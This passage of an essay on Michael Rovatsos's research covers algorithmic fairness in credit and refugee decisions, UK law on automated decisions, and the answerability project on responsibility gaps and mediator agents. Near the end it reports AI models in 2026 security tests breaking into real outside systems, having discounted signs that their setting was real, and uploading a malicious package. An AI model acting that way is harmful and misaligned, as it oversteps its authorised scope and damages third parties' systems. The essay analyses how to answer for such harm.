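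The participants judged the algorithms taking the ratings as given, but students who knew that the university used A3 could exaggerate their ratings. A student who gives every topic except their favourite a 1 makes A3 less likely to assign that favourite to anyone else.

### Credit for people in several groups at once

Rovatsos has also helped produce some of the evidence that the 2019 report found lacking. *Fair Models in Credit* (Kim, Lessmann and colleagues, 2023) examines 129,457 borrowers from a Spanish lender that offers loans of up to €700. Rovatsos and the credit researcher Galina Andreeva were among its co-authors. The researchers trained a model to predict repayment from application forms, credit records, bank transactions and details of the applicants' devices. They left out sex, age, marital status, single parenthood and number of children, then checked whether the model treated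 groups that differed in these characteristics fairly.

Their main measure averages two gaps in approval rates between a pair of groups, one among good payers and one among bad payers. They counted anything within 10 percentage points as fair. The model passed for every characteristic on its own but failed for several combinations. A negative gap in the table means lower approval rates for the first group.

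| Comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Under 25 vs older, all borrowers | +0.6 |
| Under 25 vs older, married | −15.1 |
| Under 25 vs older, one or two children | −12.1 |
| One or two children vs none, all borrowers | −0.4 |
| One or two children vs none, under 25 | −14.0 |
| Single parents vs others, all borrowers | −2.6 |
| Single parents vs others, under 25 | −12.1 |

A lender that checks only one characteristic at a time would therefore miss the problem. The young parents and young married people in the data also repaid less often, at 52% compared with about 65% for all borrowers. As in the loan example, different repayment rates make some gap in approvals hard to avoid, which explains part of the result. The result is still unfair to a young mother who would have repaid but is refused a loan because people like her defaulted.

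The result also depends on the choice of measure. The loan example above would pass this test, because the gaps of 0 points for good payers and −15 for bad payers average −7.5, which is within the 10-point limit. It would fail a test of equal approval rates with the same limit, because the lender approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 30 points. Opposite gaps can also cancel out in the average, so a lender should check the gaps for good and bad payers separately.

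These results come from a model the researchers built, and the lender's own decisions may have differed. The data also cover only people who got a loan, so they can't show how the model would treat people the lender turned away. But the study gives a reason not to assume that using less data is fairer. When the researchers used only application forms and credit records, the gap in approval rates between divorced and married people grew from 8.2 to 12.1 points.

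In *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and AI for the Disadvantaged*, Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos (2024) studied Open Banking, which lets customers share their bank records with other companies. They warn that such data can correlate with protected characteristics without anyone intending it. Their data included 180 million transactions, according to Abildgren (2024), who discussed the paper for Denmark's central bank. Spending records can help a model identify the good payers within a group, but they can also reveal who belongs to the group.

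### Refugee claims and the limits of statistics

In *When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (2025), Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta tested whether machine learning can assess fairness in refugee law, where judges have discretion and usually nobody can observe whether a rejected claimant was really in danger. In credit, by contrast, researchers can at least check whether a borrower repaid. The study used over 59,000 Canadian refugee decisions from a dataset that Barale, Klaisoongnoen and colleagues presented in *AsyLex* (2023).

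They compared outcomes across features of the cases, grouped texts with similar meanings, and trained models to predict decisions. The three methods gave different and sometimes contradictory results. The groups of similar texts didn't capture the legal reasoning, and the predictions often relied on the circumstances of a case and its procedure rather than on its legal content.

*The Judge Variable* (2025), a paper on predicting judgments, reports that the rate of successful claims in this study varied greatly with the judge, the date and the location. Grounds for persecution and assessments of credibility were less useful for prediction. *The Judge Variable* takes this as a sign that fairness is "critically compromised". Barale and colleagues are rightly more careful, because a judge who mostly hears claims from one dangerous country should grant more of them, and conditions in a country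 change over time. The pattern is a strong reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which decisions were wrong.

*Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) rejects equal outcomes across nationalities as a standard of fairness, because people from some countries are expected to have stronger claims. It instead calls a judge consistent if other judges would, on average, have decided the same cases in the same way. This is close to individual fairness, which asks whether similar people get similar outcomes. It suits courts better than comparing groups does, but somebody still has to decide which cases are similar, and judges who all make the same mistake would count as consistent.

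### The institution around the algorithm

Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues that the field has concentrated on the wrong thing. Even if COMPAS had made equally many errors for Black and White defendants, he argues, jailing people for crimes they might commit would still be questionable. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers check whether its software predicts job performance. One video tool gave the same applicant a much higher score when journalists digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. He argues that if employers use such tools to avoid fixing a broken hiring process, making the tools fair does not fix that process.

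The loan example supports part of this objection. A lender who tossed a coin for each applicant would, on average, approve half of each group, half of the good payers and half of the bad payers. This would satisfy both versions of classification parity, even though a coin toss does nothing to identify who will repay. The definitions also don't account for why only 20 people in group B can repay, which may have more to do with wages than with lending.

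Rovatsos and colleagues anticipate the objection in their 2019 report. They write that a focus on algorithmic bias can obscure discrimination that comes from broader systems, and that technical approaches are only part of the solution. They also describe critics who see algorithmic bias as one facet of "a wider ecosystem of injustice". But they mostly limit their own analysis to unintended bias against legally protected groups. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation went somewhat further in 2020, saying that the issue was whether the whole decision process is biased.

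Measurement can also draw attention to the institution, though. The refugee study began with statistics and led to questions about judges and courts. Narayanan also acknowledges some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased CV screener, and says it is hard to test whether small improvements prevent deeper reforms. The objection is strongest against organisations that treat a passed audit as proof that their decisions are just.

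### UK law on automated decisions

Narayanan says that a lack of procedural protections, such as explanations and appeals, also causes harm. UK law on these protections has changed since the 2019 report. At the time, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation barred organisations from making significant decisions about people by automated means alone, unless the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

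The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this rule with a more permissive one. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected about the decision and let them respond, contest it and have a human intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on special categories of data, which include ethnicity, health and religion. Age and sex aren't among these categories, though the Equality Act 2010 still prohibits discrimination on both grounds.

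The new rules apply when no human is meaningfully involved in a decision. Human involvement can become less meaningful over time. The 2019 report warns that people who get advice from a machine often become less critical of it, so that a tool meant to assist them ends up making the decision. The right to contest a decision also does little against bias between groups. A young parent who is refused a loan can ask for a review, but can't tell from one refusal whether the lender turns down too many young parents. Somebody has to compare the groups, which requires data on protected characteristics. The 2019 report notes that privacy law can make such data difficult to obtain, although UK law has an exemption for monitoring equality.

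### Fairness between AI agents

Other researchers have begun to apply these ideas to systems of interacting agents. In *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) imagine roads that human drivers share with AI-driven cars, which are better at finding routes and coordinating. They treat being human as a protected attribute. Under their version of demographic parity, a human-driven car and an AI-driven car that are otherwise alike should expect the same reward. With a second measure, they check whether rewards would change if the human and AI drivers swapped places, and with a third, they compare only cars that share a legitimate advantage, such as a higher speed. A city could reduce a gap in rewards by giving human drivers their own lanes.

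The paper offers definitions and leaves experiments for later. Its measure of unfairness also has a weakness, because positive and negative gaps can cancel out. If one human driver loses ten minutes compared with a similar AI-driven car and another gains ten, the total is zero, although neither pair is treated equally.

Binkyte (2025), in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, looked at how agents treat each other in conversation. In a pilot study, language-model agents negotiated over resources, with splits of 5:5, 6:4 or 7:3. Binkyte varied whether the proposals were respectful or dismissive and whether they came with a justification. Tone and justification both affected which offers the agents accepted, even when the split stayed the same. This may help agents cooperate, but an agent could also accept a worse deal for its owner because the other side was polite.

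## Answerability for autonomous systems, and his views on AI risk

A right to contest an automated decision does little good if nobody at the organisation can respond to the complaint. Rovatsos worked on this problem in Making Systems Answer, a £559,682 project led by the philosopher Shannon Vallor that ran from January 2022 to June 2024. Its partners included the NHS AI Lab and the software company SAS, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Philosophy professor awarded EPSRC UKRI grant* (2021). The researchers asked who should respond, and how, when an autonomous system harms somebody. They used "autonomous system" to mean a combination of software, machines and people that can act with little or no human supervision.

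### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists if an autonomous system causes harm but no person seems to have had enough knowledge or control to be morally responsible for it. Andreas Matthias described this problem in learning machines in 2004. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) contrast these machines with the mechanical loom, which works by itself but predictably. If a loom injures somebody in normal use, the fault therefore lies with whoever failed to foresee or prevent the injury. The makers of a learning system may be unable to foresee a particular mistake, even if the system does better than the alternatives overall.

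Suppose doctors miss 4 in every 100 tumours on a certain type of scan, and an AI system misses 2. The hospital is right to use the system, but its developers can't predict which two tumours it will miss, and may not be able to explain afterwards why it missed them. It seems unfair to blame the developers for halving the number of mistakes. Blaming the software makes no sense, because it has no moral awareness. But the two patients may reasonably feel that somebody owes them something.

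A common reply is that whoever deploys an unpredictable system is responsible for what it does. This is convincing for reckless uses, but in the example more patients would have suffered if the hospital hadn't used the system. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) summarises Daniel Tigard's argument that there is no responsibility gap. He says that if people can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible, and if they can't, they have no grounds for demanding a culprit. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also argues that autonomous AI causes no gap.

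Tigard's argument works well for blame. But a patient who accepts that nobody is to blame may still want to know what happened and what the hospital will do about it. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) distinguishes a culpability gap, which concerns blame and legal liability, from an accountability gap, which concerns the difficulty of tracing and explaining what a complex system did. Making Systems Answer was mostly about accountability.

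### The project's argument

The team presented its approach in 2023 in a symposium paper, Hatherall, Kekulluoglu and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible Agency Through Answerability*, and in a poster, Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability*. Vallor and Vierkant later worked out the philosophy in detail. The argument has roughly these steps:

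1. People often don't understand or control the causes of their own behaviour.
2. They hold one another responsible anyway, and are right to, because this makes them more responsible over time.
3. They do this largely by asking for answers, and a person can owe an answer without being to blame.
4. An autonomous system includes people who can give answers, although its software can't be a moral agent.
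5. So these people can answer for what the system does, even if none of them could have foreseen or prevented it.

For the first step, Vallor and Vierkant rely partly on experiments in which hidden cues, such as national flags, influenced people's choices. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether such findings hold up, but the step doesn't depend on them, because a doctor who misses a diagnosis may not know why. Scale is a more important difference, since one doctor's blind spot affects that doctor's patients, while a fault in a system can affect every hospital that uses it. This makes answers more necessary, and makes the fact that people have similar faults less reassuring.

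The second step comes from philosophers who see responsible agency as a skill. Vallor and Vierkant compare it to mountain biking, which takes practice, and contrast it with lactose intolerance, which a person just has. Other people's resentment and indignation provide the feedback that maintains the skill. This causal claim seems weakest for organisations, because a company can treat compensation as a cost of doing business and learn nothing.

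Their example for the third step is someone who borrows a friend's car, parks it safely and sees a passing driver hit it. The borrower did nothing wrong, but still has to tell the friend what happened and perhaps help with a police report. The hospital is in a similar position towards the two patients.

The fourth step is more controversial. Some philosophers would count a machine as responsible if it reliably followed moral norms. Vallor and Vierkant reject this because holding someone responsible should improve their grasp of moral reasons, and they think today's systems have no such grasp. The conclusion doesn't depend on this dispute, since the people involved would owe answers even if the machine did too.

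### Answers, blame and explanations

Answerability is the duty and practical ability to respond to the people a system affects. It overlaps with several other ideas, but a case where a wrong automated diagnosis leaves a patient permanently disabled can show how they differ.

| Idea | Question | What the patient might get |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Who acted wrongly? | Possibly nobody's name |
| Legal liability | Who must pay or accept a penalty? | Compensation |
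| Transparency | What can outsiders find out about the system? | Its error rates and the source of its data |
| Explanation | Why did it give this diagnosis? | The features of the scan that misled it |
| Answerability | Who must respond to the patient, and how? | An account, an apology, help, or a change to the system |

An explanation is therefore one kind of answer, but often not the one people need most. A hospital could publish everything about its software without anyone speaking to the patient. But a doctor who can't explain a mistake can still apologise and arrange treatment. Liability isn't enough either. Vallor and Vierkant imagine an autonomous vehicle that drives through a camp of homeless people to avoid a traffic jam, and argue that a corporate fine would not satisfy the victims or restore trust.

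Rovatsos, who had asked for no more AI ethics in 2018, credits the humanities with the idea. In the University of Edinburgh's *Making Systems Answer*, he says that colleagues from outside computing "came up with new ideas for how we can fill responsibility gaps", and that this was new to AI.

### What people want to know

The researchers also asked people what answers they wanted. They held 12 preliminary conversations and 13 interviews with people working in health, finance and government, including clinicians, data scientists and policy advisers. They then ran four focus groups of eight people, one for each sector and one for the public.

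Hatherall and colleagues' poster reports early results showing that people wanted to know how a system works, why it did what it did, and who else relies on it. The last question mattered more in health, where a patient may ask whether their own doctor often uses the system. People would accept answers from a machine if the stakes were low and the answers were accurate, concise and open to follow-up questions. Organisations agreed that answers were important, but their ideas of what people wanted came from experience that did not involve autonomous systems.

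Hatherall and Sethi (2025) report on the focus groups in more detail in *Exploring Expert and Public Perceptions of Answerability*. They found that answerability helps in some contexts, but that people often need to know what a system will do in future and how the organisation's values affect it, which an explanation of a past decision doesn't provide. Members of the public and professionals also disagreed about what counts as harm. This complicates any complaints process, because an organisation that doesn't recognise a harm won't think it has to answer for it. The focus groups had only 32 participants, so they are better for identifying such problems than for measuring how common they are.

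### Software that mediates

Rovatsos had worked on a similar idea in ReEnTrust, a project that ran from December 2018 to May 2021. He describes its products as AI mediation tools for resolving conflicts between online platforms and their users. The project also led to a 2021 article by Ogunniye, Legastelois, Rovatsos and others on how users perceive the trustworthiness of e-recruitment systems. Trust is relevant there because a rejected applicant may never learn whether a person read the application.

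Making Systems Answer took mediation further. Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues (2023), in *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems*, propose a mediator agent, a program that stands between an organisation and the people its decisions affect. The conversation has up to three stages:

- **Explanation.** The agent gives the reasons for a decision, and the user can correct any facts that are wrong. If the agent doesn't know the reasons, it searches the organisation's records or contacts whoever the organisation has listed as responsible for the matter.
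- **Action update.** The user can ask for a different decision. If the organisation agrees to one, the agent explains it, and the user can challenge it again.
- **Remedy.** The user can ask for compensation, a promise to change the algorithm, or a combination of remedies. The user may reject an offer or negotiate.

They illustrate this with the real case of Kathryn, a woman with endometriosis. During a hospital stay, a staff member told her she would get no more opioids, without saying why. She later discovered that prescriptions for her sick dogs were listed under her name, which had given her a high addiction-risk score. The hospital had bought the scoring system from another company, which got its data from pharmacies, the state and other healthcare providers, so it was unclear who should answer her.

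The researchers built a prototype chatbot for a case like hers. It matches each user message to one of a set of purposes, such as asking how the hospital calculated the score or stating that some information is wrong. In the example conversation, Kathryn disputes the prescriptions and the chatbot connects her to a human representative. The hospital then checks the records, restarts her treatment and offers a remedy, which she accepts.

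This is a clear improvement on what happened to her, but the scenario assumes a cooperative hospital. Under the proposal, an organisation may refuse to change a decision because it would cost too much, and the user cannot force it to. The hospital can restart the treatment, but if the dogs' prescriptions stay in the other company's data, the next hospital may get the same score. A good mediator would have to reach the people who can correct the record, and they may work for an organisation that never agreed to use the mediator.

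Keküllüoğlu, Rovatsos and Kokciyan presented a demonstration system, *Answerable Sociotechnical Systems*, at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in October 2024, according to Rovatsos's CV. The team had proposed answerability in 2023 as a way to make autonomous systems more trustworthy. When they tested this, Keküllüoğlu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding user trust and expectations in answerable sociotechnical systems* that explanations and remedies from mediator agents did not affect how much people trusted the organisations.

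The result weakens the business case for mediators more than the moral case. An organisation can become more trustworthy without people noticing, and Kathryn would need her medication back whether or not she trusted the hospital afterwards. It might even be worrying if a polite chatbot were enough to make people trust an organisation that had harmed them.

### Answers without responsibility

Organisations could install software that produces answers while nobody takes responsibility, a danger Vallor and Vierkant take seriously. They describe an airline desk agent who faces a stranded passenger but has no power to rebook the flight, nobody to call and no information beyond what the passenger already has. The agent is nominally there to answer, but the passenger knows it would be unfair to be angry with the agent. Although anger wouldn't upset a chatbot, one that only passes on decisions would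 otherwise be in the same position.

Vallor and Vierkant think this difference is crucial. When a doctor answers to a patient, the doctor risks feeling shame and losing a reputation or perhaps a career, and the patient's reaction can make the doctor more careful. Software faces none of these risks. The people behind it may include engineers, data scientists and medical evaluators, none of whom has met the patient or has a clear duty to respond. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap.

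They support the diagnosis with a variation on the case in which one medic invented, built and deployed the diagnostic system alone. This medic might understand the mistake no better than a large team would, but would clearly be the one who had to face the patient. So the main obstacle seems to be the division of labour, and opacity is secondary. The example is persuasive, although a lone inventor would probably be more dangerous than a team whose members check each other's work.

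The project partly addresses this, because its mediator agent can bring in a human at any stage and the organisation has to specify in advance who fills which role. But this human could be another desk agent. Vallor and Vierkant also consider the proposal that organisations should cultivate a responsible collective character, but reply that an AI system usually involves several organisations, and that even at a virtuous company, an employee may be able to offer only an apology. They conclude that they have diagnosed the problem precisely but have no complete solution. *The Vulnerability Gap*, a doctoral project at Edinburgh's Centre for Technomoral Futures, is due to continue the work until August 2028.

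Before deploying a system, an organisation could check whether the person who will answer complaints has the authority to reverse a decision, pay compensation and order a change to the system. This check would prevent the desk agent's predicament, though it wouldn't make anyone vulnerable in Vallor and Vierkant's sense.

### The security tests of 2026

Between July and September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Making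 Systems Answer ended two years earlier, so applying its ideas to these incidents goes beyond what Rovatsos and his colleagues wrote in the project.

The incidents have the main features of a responsibility gap. Nobody intended the break-ins, the models had false information, and whoever made the configuration error probably didn't foresee what would follow. Dividing the blame could take a long time, but Anthropic should clearly answer for the incidents, because it had built the models and was in a position to investigate them. In this respect, it is like the medic who built the system alone.

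Anthropic owed the owners of the affected systems an account of what its models had accessed or changed, help with repairs, and compensation for any losses. In one incident, a model had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, so the company also owed the repository's operators and users a prompt warning. It owed the wider public evidence that its tests had become safer. The published assessment helps explain what happened, but it can't replace a response to the people affected. It also comes from the company with the most to lose, which is a reason for outsiders to check it.

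The case also shows two weaknesses in the project's approach. First, Vallor and Vierkant describe the answerable party as someone the harmed person had trusted to take care, but the owners of these systems had not entrusted Anthropic with anything, so the duty to answer must come from the harm itself. Second, a mediator agent responds only when someone asks a question, but the victim of a break-in may not know that it happened, so answering has to begin with finding the victims and telling them.

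### His public views on AI

Rovatsos gave a more general view of AI in *With an AI to the future*, a University of Edinburgh feature that his CV dates to January 2022, the month the project began. He described AI as "clever tools" that make life easier and safer, with an intelligence quite unlike that of humans. He said machines with anything like human intelligence were at least decades away, and wondered whether people should strive for them at all. He saw that ambition as largely an attempt by humans to understand themselves.

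He also said that AI systems were only good at single, narrow tasks, and that getting dressed, loading the dishwasher and writing a short poem were hard for machines because they take so much background knowledge. The poem is no longer a good example, since language models can write one in seconds. The other two also require a body, so progress in language is weak evidence of progress on them.

The general claim has held up poorly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 did 41.3% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index at least as well as a human professional. The best score reported in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) was 2.5%. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge also used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean community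 certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), using a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A model that fails at more than half of the freelance projects can't yet do everything people do, but "decades" now looks far too long for most intellectual work.

The harm a system can do depends on its abilities, not on whether it resembles a person. Rovatsos could reply that these systems are still tools and don't think like humans, and he may be right, but that is less reassuring than it was in 2022. In the feature, he said that some of AI's problems had arisen from techniques such as training on biased historical data, not because the systems were smart. That fairly describes the cases he had in mind, such as image software that labelled pictures of Black people as primates, but it doesn't fit the 2026 break-ins, which required considerable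 skill.

His view of developers' duties has held up much better. He criticised the technology industry for making things first and fixing them later, and said that anyone who releases new technology has to "make sure it's not harmful". He compared AI with railways and aviation, which were also dangerous at first, but added that a digital fault could affect millions of people almost instantly. He therefore wanted safety checks like those for medical devices. He also wanted the law to treat undisclosed deepfakes like counterfeit money wherever the public has an interest in authenticity, though he considered the manipulation of public debate an old problem.

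In the same feature, Rovatsos also called for systems that could work autonomously in complex environments, and from October 2021 to September 2022 he led a £371,313 project on advanced autonomy and human-AI collaboration. He expected AI to help with financial crises, climate change and poverty, but said that "ultimately the humans will still be in charge". In January 2025, BBC Radio 4 interviewed him for an episode of *The Artificial Human* titled "Should AI have a 'kill switch'?"

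The 2022 feature gives no estimate of the risk that AI will cause a global catastrophe. Rovatsos's forecast about human-like machines isn't such an estimate, since dangerous systems need not be human-like. His remark that much of the debate about AI's ethical risks is speculative isn't one either.
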